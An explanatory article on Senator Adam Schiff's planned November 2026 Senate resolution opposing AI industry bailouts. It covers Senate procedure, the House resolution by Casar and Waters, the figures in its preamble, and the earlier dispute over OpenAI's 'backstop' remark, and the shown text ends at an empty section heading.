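# Senator Adam Schiff's "no AI bailouts" Senate resolution (November 2026)

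## Schiff's proposal and what a Senate resolution can do

In November 2026, Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, planned to introduce a Senate resolution against bailouts for the artificial intelligence industry. A bailout is public support that spares a failing company, or those who financed it, from losses. Through the resolution, the Senate would declare that Congress must not rescue AI companies or their wealthy investors if the industry gets into trouble, but this declaration would not have the force of law. Schiff's plan followed a similar House resolution that Greg Casar of Texas and Maxine Waters of California introduced on 29 October. It came amid a sharp fall in share prices and warnings from central banks about how AI companies raise money.

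Schiff, a former federal prosecutor, sat in the House from 2001 to 2024, chaired its Intelligence Committee and led the prosecution in Donald Trump's first impeachment trial. Californians elected him to the Senate in November 2024. OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and Alphabet all have their headquarters in California, so he represents the home state of several of the companies he would refuse to bail out.

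Before his November resolution on the industry's finances, Schiff had treated AI mostly as a question of safety. In March 2026 he was drafting a bill to restrict the use of AI in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, according to an Axios story that Senator Adam Schiff's office (2026) republished. He was doing so amid a dispute between the Trump administration and Anthropic over the government's access to the company's models. In September, Schiff (2026) asked in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* whether Congress was "asleep at the wheel". He called himself far from an expert, but said he had spent four years learning about AI from companies and researchers, many of them in California. He worried that developers would lose control of AI agents and that AI would disrupt the economy and national security. He wanted a law requiring every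 AI company to admit independent monitors, and cited social media as a warning because Congress had left private companies to regulate themselves and, in his view, it had failed.

### What Schiff has said

Schiff made his case in a *Wall Street Journal* opinion article on 19 November, "No AI Company Is Too Big to Fail". Schiff (2026) gave its main point in a short Substack note the same day. He wrote that vast sums are pouring into an industry of "great promise, but also great peril", and that one of the perils is systemic, meaning that trouble in AI could damage the whole economy. He argued that Congress should therefore make clear that no AI company is too big to fail and that "there will be no taxpayer-funded bailout".

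People call a firm too big to fail when its collapse would do so much damage to others that they expect the government to prevent it. By that definition, Schiff's two statements seem to conflict. If the industry's finances threaten the whole economy, the failure of a large AI company could do the kind of damage that has led governments to step in before. The statements are consistent only if the second is a pledge about policy. On that reading, Schiff accepts that a failure could hurt many people but still asks Congress to rule out a rescue, presumably so that lenders and shareholders take more care while the boom lasts, though they may not believe the pledge.

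The plan for a resolution became public on 23 November, four days after the article. The news site Semafor, citing an unnamed source, reported that Schiff would introduce it when Congress returned. Political Wire's *Adam Schiff Plans No-AI-Bailouts Resolution* (2026) reproduces the core of that report. Under the reported plan, if the industry falters, Congress should refuse to bail out companies and rich investors who make "speculative bets on the AI boom" at the expense of working families. Semafor added that Schiff would be the first senator to introduce such a measure.

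This clause is the only wording made public so far, and it may come from a draft that Schiff will revise. It leaves some large questions open. It covers corporations and wealthy investors, but much of the money in AI belongs to pension funds and ordinary savers who own technology shares, and a rescue aimed at them would also support the companies. "Speculative bets" implies a line between speculation and ordinary investment, but the clause doesn't specify where Schiff would draw it. The phrase about working families is also ambiguous. It could describe every bailout, or it could be a condition, in which case the ban might not cover a government loan that the company repaid with interest.

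Schiff's clause concerns what Congress must not do. Manríquez (2026) points out in *‘Let Them Fail’*, an article on the House resolution, that the Federal Reserve and the Treasury have emergency powers they can use without a new vote of Congress. Read strictly, Schiff's clause would not cover those powers.

Schiff widened his appeal slightly on 1 December, when he released a video on the subject. In the accompanying text, *AI Isn’t Too Big to Fail*, Schiff (2026) called on Congress "and regulators" to make sure that American families do not pay if the bubble bursts. He put the amount invested in AI over the past year at $1 trillion and warned of a possible financial crisis if technology companies cannot pay back their investors. He did not give a source there for the figure, or specify whether it was a worldwide total or included what companies spend out of their own profits. The inclusion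 of profits matters to his argument because companies must repay lenders but not shareholders, so a trillion dollars of borrowed money would be far more dangerous to the financial system than a trillion dollars of retained profit. The total alone is therefore not enough to judge how much of the risk he describes exists.

Schiff did not mention the resolution in that text. As of early December 2026, it is publicly known only from Semafor's report, and news coverage has not provided its text, number, cosponsors or date of introduction. "When Congress returns" most naturally means the end of the Thanksgiving break. The Senate was back in session by 2 December, so Schiff could already have introduced the resolution, though he would have good reasons to wait for the new Congress in January. Resolutions do not always make news on the day they are filed. The authoritative source is Congress.gov,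 Congress's public database, which lists every measure by number.

### How a simple resolution works

Congress uses the word "resolution" for three instruments. A joint resolution passes both chambers, nearly always goes to the president, and becomes law the way a bill does. A concurrent resolution must also pass both chambers but doesn't go to the president. Congress uses it to state a common view or to manage its own business, such as the annual budget plan. A simple resolution needs to pass only one chamber. On matters outside that chamber's own affairs, it states an opinion and has no force of law. The plan Semafor described fits this last form, which Casar and Waters also chose in the House.

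Schiff wrote that Congress must make its position clear, but a simple resolution would state only the Senate's position. To state a joint position, the two chambers would have to agree on a concurrent resolution. Failing that, each could adopt its own statement, and the wording might well differ.

Such resolutions follow a fixed format, which the House draft by Casar (2026) illustrates. The title begins "Expressing the sense of the House of Representatives"; a Senate version would express the sense of the Senate. A preamble follows, in which each paragraph opens with "Whereas" and gives a reason for the declaration: the 2008 crisis, the debts of AI companies, high share prices. The operative part, where the chamber declares its opinion, comes last. Senators deal with the preamble separately, after the operative part, so a senator who opposes bailouts but doubts that AI is a bubble could in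 principle vote for the declaration and against the reasons.

Any senator can submit a simple resolution while the Senate is in session, with or without cosponsors, and needs no permission from party leaders. The Senate's clerks number these resolutions in order over each two-year Congress, using the prefix "S. Res." What happens next depends on whether any senator objects.

If no senator objects, the Senate can adopt the resolution in less than a minute. A senator asks for unanimous consent to take it up at once, the presiding officer hears no objection, and the Senate adopts it without a recorded vote. Party staff normally check with every senator's office beforehand. The Senate adopts hundreds of resolutions this way in each Congress, most of them to congratulate a team or mark an anniversary. But a single senator can block this by objecting, and a resolution aimed at a whole industry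 and its investors could easily draw an objection.

A disputed resolution usually goes to a committee, which the presiding officer chooses by subject on the parliamentarian's advice. A resolution on bailouts would most likely go to the Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs, whose jurisdiction includes the Federal Reserve and financial aid to business. The chair decides whether the committee will consider it, and many resolutions that express an opinion get no further. If the committee sends it back to the full Senate, the majority leader must find floor time for it. A majority of the senators voting can adopt it, but opponents can prolong the debate until 60 senators vote to end it.

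A Senate resolution is final once the Senate adopts it, without going to the House or the president. The Constitution also prevents it from changing the law, however it is worded. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a provision that let one chamber of Congress overturn the attorney general's decisions on deportation. The Court held that Congress can alter legal rights and duties only by passing a measure through both chambers and presenting it to the president. A Senate resolution therefore could not remove any emergency power from the Treasury or the Federal Reserve. It would not bind the Senate either, so senators who voted for it could vote for a rescue a month later.

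Resolutions of this kind have occasionally mattered, and the best-known one did because the president needed a later Senate vote. In July 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution by Robert Byrd and Chuck Hagel opposing any climate treaty that set emission limits for rich countries without new commitments from developing ones, or that would seriously harm the American economy. The Clinton administration still signed the Kyoto Protocol the following year. It never sent the protocol to the Senate, because ratification would have required two thirds of the senators voting, and the resolution had already shown how they would vote.

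Part of the AI case is similar. If a rescue required new money from Congress, a lopsided Senate vote against bailouts would give investors evidence about the chances of getting it. But the resolution could only make a rescue politically riskier if the Federal Reserve and the Treasury could act on their existing authority, without another vote.

A resolution submitted in December 2026 would also have very little time, because the 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027 and pending measures lapse then. If Schiff's were still pending, he would have to submit it again in the 120th Congress under a new number, as the sponsors of the House resolution must do with theirs. If the Senate had already adopted it, it would remain on the record as the opinion of the previous Senate.

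### Prospects under the new majority

Republicans hold the Senate by 53 seats to 47 and control its schedule until January, when Democrats take over after winning a majority in the 3 November midterm elections. PBS News' *Democrats take control of the Senate after winning key midterm races* (2026), an Associated Press report from election night, lists Democratic victories in Iowa, Kansas, Texas, South Carolina, Ohio and North Carolina. The party needed a net gain of four seats. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Democrats to take control of the Senate in January* (2026) gives the final Senate count as 56 to 44. Democrats also won the House, which was still undecided on election night.

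Control of the schedule matters a lot to a measure like Schiff's. Gioino (2026) explains in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* that from January, Democrats will decide which bills get votes and which chief executives have to testify. Her article also gives a fair example of what happens to AI measures from the minority now. Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent who sits with the Democrats, wrote a bill with Casar to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. It went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September and has not moved. On 2 December Sanders declared AI a national emergency on the Senate floor, although only the president can formally do that, and no vote followed. He plans to bring the bill back in January. A no-bailout resolution filed in December would face the same Republican control of committees and floor time, which is the main reason to think Schiff might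 hold it back or treat a December filing as a first draft.

With 56 votes, the Democrats could adopt the resolution on their own once debate had closed. Closing debate against organised opposition would also take four Republicans, even if every Democrat voted to do so. It is hard to guess how several of the incoming Democrats would vote on AI bailouts, because they won in states that Trump carried easily in 2024.

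Trump has promised to use his veto against the Democrats' agenda, PBS News reported. A simple resolution has no legal force, but it also doesn't go to the president, so he can't block it. He could veto a binding law, such as one that narrowed the emergency lending powers. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of those voting in each chamber. With every senator present, that means 67 votes, 11 more than the Democrats will have. A statement of opinion is one of the few things a party that holds Congress but not the White House can finish by itself, so its adoption would reveal little about whether Congress could pass a binding prohibition.

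The House may well act first. Casar has said he wants a floor vote there early in the new Congress, according to Manríquez, and Waters is in line to chair the Financial Services Committee. Manríquez thinks the change of control opens binding limits on emergency lending to serious debate for the first time. Such limits could now get a hearing and a committee vote, but enactment would still require Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto.

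### Reactions and public opinion

In a passage that Political Wire quotes, Semafor interpreted Schiff's move as a sign that Democrats expect talk of the industry's "precarious financing" to appeal to voters who are wary of AI and corporate power. That interpretation goes beyond what the unnamed source disclosed about the resolution. The timing fits it only loosely, because the plan came out three weeks after one national election and almost two years before the next, and Schiff's own term runs until January 2031. However, the plan did come out just as Democrats were deciding what to do with their new majorities.

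Polls give solid support to the first half of Semafor's reading, that voters are wary of AI. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), an Associated Press article, describes a poll of US adults by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research. In that poll, 64% thought AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". Few respondents thought either party had an advantage in handling AI, and 67% disapproved of Trump's performance on it, so Democrats could gain support on the issue. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the end of September, 73% were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies.

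None of these questions concerns money. No pollster appears to have published a question about an AI bailout, so the second half of Semafor's reading, that attacking the industry's finances will win votes, is for now a guess. General unease about AI is a poor guide to opinion on a bailout. About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll also considered it extremely or very important that the government protect the country's workforce, and most attached high importance to economic growth. Someone with those priorities might oppose a rescue as a gift to rich investors, but might accept one if the alternative looked like mass layoffs and shrunken pensions. Answers would also depend heavily on wording, because the term "bailout" encourages opposition, and a question about emergency loans to protect jobs would probably get more support.

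The idea has at least one open supporter on the right. In *Democrats Accidentally Made the Case for Capitalism on AI Bailouts*, published on the conservative site Townhall, Bolt (2026) argued that the House resolution's sponsors had unintentionally defended the free market and that Republicans should embrace the position. *Adam Schiff Just Sent AI Companies a Pretty Harsh Message* (Charles, 2026), published on Townhall the day of Semafor's report, presented Schiff's plan as a call on Congress to refuse bailouts.

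Bolt's column doesn't show that four Republican senators would support the resolution, but many in the party have long held that those who take the profits of a risky venture should also take its losses. Rivalry with China could lead Republicans to favor a bailout instead. Trump has resisted calls to slow AI development because he fears that China would gain an advantage, and Republicans could cite the same fear to justify rescuing a failing American AI company.

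Republican support would depend largely on what else Schiff puts in the text. Casar's draft opposes rescuing companies and demands public support for "all harmed Americans", and all 13 original House sponsors are Democrats. The clause Semafor published from Schiff's resolution contains no aid programme. If Schiff adds none, a Republican who agrees with Bolt could vote for the resolution without endorsing new public spending.

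## What the House resolution says

The House measure, H.Res. 1642, is much longer than the one clause of Schiff's resolution that is public. It lists the rescues that the House would oppose and the people the government should help instead. Casar and Waters unveiled it on 28 October 2026, and *House Progressives Throw Down a Marker* (Dayen, 2026) reported on it that day in *The American Prospect*, a progressive magazine. Some later coverage, including *Democrats Push to Prevent Taxpayer Bailouts for AI Companies* (Luckey, 2026), uses that date. They formally introduced it on 29 October, according to *Ranking Member Maxine Waters and Congressional Progressive Caucus Chair Greg Casar Lead* (2026), a press release from House Financial Services Committee Democrats. The magazine also posted Casar's draft, which leaves the resolution number blank but matches the passages that Manríquez quotes from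 the filed version.

Casar chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, the left wing of the House Democrats, and Waters is the senior Democrat on the Financial Services Committee. The other 11 sponsors are Danny Davis, Jesús "Chuy" García, Delia Ramirez and Jan Schakowsky of Illinois, André Carson of Indiana, Chris Deluzio of Pennsylvania, Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, Pramila Jayapal of Washington, Analilia Mejia of New Jersey, Brad Sherman of California and Rashida Tlaib of Michigan. Casar had spent the summer promoting a wider AI programme. Semafor's August article *Progressive lawmakers prepare AI regulation push* (2026) mentions the ban on superintelligence and a tax on AI to pay for a jobs programme.

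Thirteen organisations endorsed the resolution, according to the Congressional Progressive Caucus' *Reps. Casar, Waters Lead Democratic Resolution Opposing A.I. Bubble Bailout* (2026). Most work on finance, labor or retirement, including the American Federation of Teachers, Americans for Financial Reform, the Center for Responsible Lending, Jobs With Justice and Social Security Works. The American Economic Liberties Project, which campaigns against monopolies, and the progressive network Indivisible also signed on. Another endorser was the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from AI and best known for its 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Its endorsement is unusual because bankruptcy policy is outside its usual work, but a company that can't count on a rescue may have less reason to borrow money to race ahead.

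### The rescues the House would oppose

The first operative clause has three overlapping parts. The first part opposes any measure to rescue "insolvent artificial intelligence-related firms", or to protect their senior executives from accountability for reckless conduct that helped cause the failure. The second opposes "special assistance" from any federal agency, and names the Federal Reserve, the Treasury and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. It applies whether the assistance comes through emergency lending under section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act, the Treasury's Exchange Stabilization Fund, capital injections, debt guarantees "or otherwise". The third opposes using any other federal money to keep insolvent AI firms out of bankruptcy.

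The word "insolvent" considerably limits the seemingly exhaustive list of tools. An insolvent company owes more than its assets are worth or can't pay its debts on time, depending on the legal test. An illiquid company is short of cash, though its assets may still exceed its debts. In the preamble, Casar criticizes the Federal Reserve for lending in 2008 to institutions facing "insolvency or illiquidity", but the clause on rescues mentions only insolvency. A Treasury secretary who wanted to help an AI developer could therefore argue that the company was merely illiquid. That would be hard to disprove in a crisis, when the value of a half-built data center is uncertain.

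The clause does not cover help that comes before a failure, such as a backstop, in which the government promises in advance to cover some losses, for instance by guaranteeing the loans for a new data center. The clause mentions debt guarantees only as a way to rescue insolvent firms, so a guarantee for a healthy company would fall outside it. So would a share purchase like the government's in August 2025, when it took about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel, which was struggling but solvent.

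The clause could be much broader for banks and other lenders. It opposes special assistance to "financial firms with exposure to the artificial intelligence sector", and it is unclear whether the word "insolvent", earlier in the sentence, also applies to them. If it doesn't, the House would be opposing emergency help for any sound bank that had lent to a data center, even in a general panic. The resolution's title supports the narrower reading, because it refers to institutions facing insolvency or collapse because of their exposure. The clause also covers only assistance meant to keep the firm operating or to prevent its orderly resolution, the statutory process for winding down a failing financial firm, so an agency could argue that its purpose was instead to protect the markets as a whole.

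The sponsors' own summary does not address this problem. The Congressional Progressive Caucus's list of what the resolution opposes includes special assistance to insolvent AI companies but not to the financial firms exposed to them. Those firms are the more likely candidates for a rescue, since the tools in the clause come mostly from the 2008 banking crisis.

### Bankruptcy, executives and aid

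The second operative clause calls for AI companies to go through ordinary bankruptcy, and financial firms through orderly resolution, instead of being rescued. Casar's draft adds that these proceedings should promote competition, support workers and consumers, prioritize people with pensions and retirement savings, and avoid concentrating more power in technology or finance.

Some of these aims are hard to reconcile with each other or with current law. The buyers best able to afford a failed developer's models and computing contracts would probably be its largest competitors, so the sale that raised the most money for pension funds could also reduce competition. Bankruptcy courts rank claims by type, generally with shareholders last, so a judge could not put a pension fund's shares ahead of a bank's loan just because the fund's members are retired teachers. The resolution would not change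 that order because, as Luckey points out, it leaves existing bankruptcy law intact.

The draft says senior executives "found to have taken excessive risks", or to have broken the law or their duties to the company, should pay penalties and return their gains. They should also give up anything they bought with those gains, including mansions, yachts, private aircraft, art and survival bunkers. Manríquez adds golden parachutes (large payments promised to executives when they leave) and shares they have not yet fully earned.

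Excessive risk is a much looser standard than fraud. An executive who borrows heavily, tells investors and then goes bankrupt has probably broken no law. Luckey notes that prosecutors would need evidence of a violation. Casar's statement in the caucus's press release was narrower: "executives who commit fraud should be held accountable." The list of yachts and bunkers is perhaps mainly meant to draw a contrast with 2008, when, according to the preamble, almost nobody involved in fraudulent securities faced legal consequences.

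According to Manríquez, the sponsors want unemployment insurance, food and housing assistance, protection for retirement savers, targeted help for poorer households and people close to retirement, and federal spending to create jobs and protect state and local payrolls. They also want automatic stabilizers, which are benefits that start in a downturn without a new vote of Congress. The caucus's list includes reforms to prevent later bubbles but no cost estimate. Luckey reports that Casar and Waters want more disclosure of AI debt, infrastructure financing and deals between technology companies and their lenders. Disclosure is the demand most likely to help before a crash, since lenders could use the information when deciding whether to lend.

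Dean Baker, an economist at the Center for Economic and Policy Research, praised the resolution in the caucus's release as a way to make sure that "any bailout" would benefit the whole country. His phrasing describes the plan fairly, since the sponsors expect large public spending after a crash and want to decide in advance who gets it.

### The figures in the preamble

Casar's draft has 23 introductory paragraphs and cites no sources for its numbers. The sponsors argue there that an AI crash could be at least as bad as the dot-com bust or the 2008 crisis, and that earlier rescues encouraged excessive risk-taking. Much of the case for an AI bubble is based on share prices.

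One paragraph attributes up to 75 percent of the returns of the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies, since October 2022 to AI-related stocks. Michael Cembalest, a strategist at J.P. Morgan Asset Management, published the same percentage in September 2025 for returns since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. If the sponsors relied on his work, their number was already a year old. It is also weaker evidence about AI than it looks, because the companies counted as AI-related include Microsoft and Alphabet, which earn much of their profit from business software and search advertising.

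November's fall in share prices would not have changed this percentage much. Suppose the index had doubled from 100 to 200, with AI stocks producing 75 of the 100 points gained and now making up half the index. A 10 percent drop in those stocks alone would remove 10 points, leaving AI stocks with 65 of the remaining 90 points gained, or 72 percent.

The draft also puts the market value of one unnamed AI firm at roughly 16 percent of US gross domestic product (GDP), compared with less than 6 percent for the leading technology firm of the 1990s at its peak. The AI firm is presumably Nvidia, whose chips most AI companies use. In October 2025 it became the first company worth $5 trillion, or about 16 percent of GDP. The 1990s figure fits Cisco, a maker of networking equipment, which peaked at around $550 billion, or 5.5 percent of GDP, in March 2000. It is too low for Microsoft, which had reached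 about $615 billion, or slightly more than 6 percent, three months earlier.

That small discrepancy doesn't affect the comparison, but Casar draws too much from it when he writes in the draft that AI share prices have "inflated even more" than those of the 1990s giants. A company can be worth more relative to GDP because investors are overexcited or because it earns more, and the ratio alone doesn't show which. At its peak, Cisco was valued at well over a hundred times its annual profit, a far higher multiple than Nvidia's when it reached $5 trillion.

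The preamble's largest figure is a combined value of more than $27 trillion, or more than 80 percent of GDP, for "10 or fewer" AI-related companies. The two numbers are consistent if GDP is below $33.75 trillion. This total was the most vulnerable to the November fall. A 4 percent drop would bring any total between $27 trillion and $28 trillion below $27 trillion, so the stated amount was probably too high after the fall. The 16 percent figure would also have fallen, by about 1.6 points for every 10 percent drop in the firm's share price. But the share price would have to fall by more than 60 percent to make the firm no larger, relative to the economy, than the leaders of the dot-com boom.

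The draft states that the costs and revenues of major AI firms are not publicly available. That claim was also becoming outdated before the resolution was filed, because Anthropic had published a prospectus for its share offering on 26 October. Dayen reports that the company had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and lost $80.7 billion, though Anthropic attributed much of the loss to an accounting change.

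Anthropic's accounts also show a gap between the preamble and the clauses that follow it. The draft describes the firms in the $27 trillion group as "posting record profits". Such companies can lose a third of their market value and still pay every bill. Their shareholders would be much poorer, which could hurt the economy badly, but the companies would not be insolvent, so the clause against rescues would not apply to them. That clause is more likely to matter for younger developers that lose money and for their lenders, and the share-price figures reveal little about either group.

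### What makes a firm "AI-related"

The clause on rescues does not define "artificial intelligence-related" or specify how much exposure a financial firm must have. These omissions hardly matter for OpenAI or Anthropic, but they do for the companies' suppliers and investors, who could suffer heavy losses without developing any AI themselves.

A chipmaker is the easiest of these cases. Anthropic has planned obligations of between $518 billion and $807 billion over the next decade, depending on how they are counted, and as much as 80 percent of that can't be canceled, according to Dayen. The obligations include $161 billion for Broadcom and $86 billion for Nvidia. Nvidia is AI-related by any sensible definition. Broadcom designs AI chips but also sells networking equipment and business software, so whether it counts could depend on whether one AI product line is enough or most of the revenue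 must come from AI. The clause also seems to apply to any AI-related firm, whatever caused its failure. Read literally, it would rule out rescuing an insolvent Broadcom even if its software business had ruined it.

An electric utility is harder to classify. Suppose one borrows to build power plants and lines for data centers that then close. It isn't a financial firm, so the words about exposure don't apply, and the clause covers it only if selling power to data centers makes it AI-related. The resolution's title covers it more clearly, since it refers to any company facing insolvency because of stress in the AI market. Cembalest's group of AI stocks included utilities, so if the sponsors took the 75 percent figure from him, their preamble already counts some utilities among AI stocks. A bankrupt utility can keep supplying power, as PG&E did in California throughout its bankruptcy in 2019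 and 2020. But state regulators could also let a utility recover its losses through higher electricity bills. The resolution would not prevent this rescue by customers, because it concerns federal help.

If a pension fund counts as a "financial firm", the clause opposes special assistance to it, even though the sponsors want retirement savers protected. Almost any pension fund that owns a broad selection of American shares has exposure to AI, and some have also put money into the private funds that lend to data centers. In 2021 Congress set up a programme called Special Financial Assistance for union pension plans close to insolvency. Casar and Waters would presumably support similar help after an AI crash. They could argue that it was meant to pay retirees, not to keep a financial business running, but the wording doesn't settle whether the clause would still apply.

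The House resolution sets no minimum exposure for the banks and insurers it covers. A bank with 1 percent of its loans in data centers and a credit fund with half its money there both have exposure. The bank may also have lent to the fund, which would add indirect exposure that is hard to measure. A binding law would need a threshold, such as a share of revenue for AI companies and a share of assets for lenders, and a date on which to measure it. A statement of opinion doesn't need a threshold, but without one, a lender can't tell from the text whether the House opposes its rescue.

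### How Schiff's wording differs

Schiff's clause, as Political Wire quotes it, uses neither of these terms. It targets "corporations and wealthy investors" who make speculative bets on AI. This fairly clearly excludes a teachers' pension fund, which is not a wealthy investor in any ordinary sense. Nvidia and Broadcom are corporations, so whether the clause covers them would depend on whether building up capacity for AI customers is a speculative bet. That is harder to decide for a utility, which generally has a legal duty to serve the customers in its area. Schiff's wording handles ordinary savers better, but it requires a definition of speculation instead of a definition of an AI company.

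His clause could also apply sooner than the House text. It applies if the AI industry should "falter" and doesn't mention insolvency, so it would more easily cover a loan to a company that was solvent but short of cash. The press release for his *Wall Street Journal* article went further. Its opening, carried by Targeted News Service, includes a headline that rejects any role for taxpayers as a "backstop" and a line from the article that Congress and taxpayers "won't act as its fail-safe". Both terms cover promises of support made while the companies are still healthy, which the House clause mostly does not cover.

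The House text is stronger on who might carry out a rescue, because it names the agencies and emergency powers that Schiff's clause leaves out. The reported clause does not address executives. Schiff could add the House's list of agencies to his text, and the House sponsors could extend their resolution to cover companies that are not yet insolvent.

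## What counts as a bailout

Schiff and the House sponsors both oppose bailouts, but the government can help an AI company in many ways that few people would call a bailout. A bailout is public support that spares a failing company or its financiers from losses. Whether a measure qualifies therefore depends on whether the recipient is failing, who escapes a loss, and whether the public gets fair value for its money. Fair value matters because a government that pays the market price for something it needs is making a purchase rather than providing support, even if the seller badly needed the sale.

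Several other kinds of help overlap with bailouts. A subsidy lowers the cost of something the government wants more of, such as chip factories, and usually goes to healthy and failing companies alike. A backstop, such as a loan guarantee, may cost the government nothing for years. A government purchase gives the public goods or services in return. An equity stake makes the government a part owner that gains and loses with the other shareholders. Emergency lending to a whole market is open to any sound borrower with enough collateral, usually because ordinary lenders have panicked. Any of these except a fairly priced purchase can become a bailout if the recipient is in bad enough shape and the terms are generous enough.

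### Illiquid and insolvent companies

Whether a company is failing depends partly on what its assets are worth. Suppose a data-center company has the following accounts, in billions of dollars, before and after its buildings and chips lose value.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | 2 | 2 |
| Data centers and chips | 98 | 68 |
| **Total assets** | **100** | **70** |
| Debt due this month | 10 | 10 |
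| Debt due later | 70 | 70 |
| **Total debt** | **80** | **80** |
| **Assets minus debt** | **20** | **−10** |

Before the fall, the company is illiquid. It must repay $10 billion this month and has only $2 billion in cash, but its assets exceed its debts by $20 billion. A government loan of $8 billion would cover the shortfall. After the repayment, the company would have $98 billion of assets and $78 billion of debt, and the government could reasonably expect its money back. The loan would still benefit the shareholders, because without it the company might have to sell data centers in a hurry for less than they are worth.

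After the fall, the company is insolvent. Its shares are worthless, and if the lenders split the loss evenly in a bankruptcy that cost nothing to run, they would recover 87.5 cents on the dollar. If the government instead makes the same $8 billion loan, lenders whose debts fall due this month collect their full $10 billion, which is $1.25 billion more than they would have recovered in the bankruptcy. The company then has $68 billion of assets and $78 billion of debt, so the government and the remaining lenders can expect to recover about 87 cents on the dollar. The government loses about $1 billion. The loan leaves the company as insolvent as before, and taxpayers bear most of the cost of repaying one group of lenders in full.

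Judged by whether its assets exceed its debts, the company becomes insolvent when its data centers and chips are worth less than $78 billion, about a fifth below their original value. An official deciding on the loan in a crisis would have to guess whether their value had fallen that far. Under the other legal test, whether a company can pay its debts on time, this one was already insolvent before its assets lost value.

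### OpenAI's "backstop" remark

The public argument about AI bailouts started when OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, wanted cheaper loans. By November 2025 the company was planning to spend about $1.4 trillion on computing over eight years, roughly 70 times its annual revenue. On 5 November its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told a *Wall Street Journal* conference that OpenAI was looking to banks, private equity and perhaps governments to help finance chips. When the interviewer asked whether she meant a subsidy, Friar spoke of "the backstop, the guarantee that allows the financing to happen". *OpenAI Sarah Friar sparks firestorm* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2025) includes a transcript of her remarks.

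Friar also said a guarantee would reduce the cost of borrowing and raise the loan-to-value ratio, the share of an asset's price that lenders will finance. If lenders covered 80 percent of a $10 billion chip order instead of 60 percent, for example, OpenAI would need $2 billion of its own money instead of $4 billion. The interviewer asked if she meant a federal backstop for chip investment, and Friar replied, "Exactly." She added that there was nothing to announce.

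She withdrew the remark the same day in a LinkedIn post, writing that OpenAI was not seeking a government backstop for its infrastructure commitments and that the word "backstop" had muddied her point. The guarantee she had described would not have been a bailout when the government signed it, because OpenAI was not failing. But it would have committed taxpayers to bail out OpenAI's lenders if the company defaulted, and lenders would have offered better terms because of that protection.

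OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded the next day on X that "we do not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI datacenters" (Gülen, 2025, *Altman rejects idea of federal bailout after CFO floats "backstop" proposal*). He added that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions. In the same post, he wrote, "If we screw up and can't fix it, we should fail" (CIOL, 2025).

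Altman did not rule out other kinds of support. He said OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees for American chip factories but had not formally applied for any. That doesn't fully explain Friar's remark, which was about paying for the newest chips, not building the factories that make them. Altman also suggested that governments could build and own computing capacity, or agree to buy a lot of it and decide how to use it. Such a deal would be a purchase if the price was fair, though it could still bring the supplier a great deal of money.

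Altman had recently been less categorical about rescues. On a podcast with the economist Tyler Cowen, he said that when something gets big enough, the federal government is "kind of the insurer of the last resort", according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI's Sam Altman is not looking for government rescue*. His examples were financial crises and badly run insurance companies. He was predicting what governments would do, not asking for help, but lenders who believed the prediction might well lend to OpenAI at lower rates. In his November post, he limited the government's role as insurer to catastrophes, such as a massive cyberattack carried out with AI.

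OpenAI had already asked for federal support of another kind. In a letter to the White House science office on 27 October, Lehane (2025), the company's chief global affairs officer, proposed extending a tax credit for chip factories to AI servers and AI data centers. He also recommended grants, loans and loan guarantees, but for manufacturers of products such as transformers, copper and electrical steel. Altman's denial about guarantees is therefore consistent with the letter, but he did not mention the tax credit, which could have been worth billions of dollars to OpenAI and its partners.

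### The administration's answer and Warren's letter

David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, also responded on 6 November, writing on X that "there will be no federal bailout for AI" and that other developers would replace any that failed. In a second post, quoted in Tangermann's *Trump Admin Says It's Not Bailing Out the AI Industry*, he said the administration did want to make permits and power generation easier. The next day, unnamed officials also ruled out a backstop, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025). Neither Sacks nor the officials ruled out tax credits.

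Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts is the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, the committee most likely to receive Schiff's resolution. In a letter to Sacks and the White House science director, Michael Kratsios, on 18 November (Senate Banking Committee, 2025), she asked what loan guarantees, tax credits or similar subsidies they planned to give AI companies. She also asked about their meetings with the companies and any plan for an "explicit or implicit backstop". An implicit backstop is an unwritten expectation of rescue. An administration can easily deny having one, but the denial doesn't necessarily remove the expectation.

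Warren suspected that OpenAI might be deliberately entangling itself with the government and the economy so that Washington would have to step in. Her letter's evidence is that OpenAI was losing money, making large debt-backed deals and lobbying for support, which is also consistent with a company simply wanting to grow fast and borrow cheaply. She also overstated part of the October letter. She wrote that OpenAI had requested guarantees or grants that could "prop up its risky investments in commercial data centers", but Lehane had recommended them for manufacturers. An earlier OpenAI letter, from March 2025, supports her claim better. As she quotes it, the company sought tax credits, loans and other help for firms "building AI infrastructure", which would include OpenAI.

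Unlike Schiff, Warren did not try to rule out every form of help for the industry. She called tax credits and loan guarantees important tools to support critical industries, but objected to using them in ways that left taxpayers with the risk while executives took the profit. Other Democrats also differed. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York said that week that Congress should not entertain a bailout if the bubble burst, according to Quartz. Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon told Quartz that he would not sign off until "vigorous oversight" was in place, which suggests he might agree to a rescue under the right conditions.

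Sacks had still not replied when Warren (2026) wrote to Altman on 28 January 2026. She pointed out that Altman had declined guarantees for OpenAI but had not rejected federal loans and guarantees for the industry as a whole, from which OpenAI would benefit. Among other things, she asked whether the company would share any gains from federal support with taxpayers.

### A public stake in AI companies

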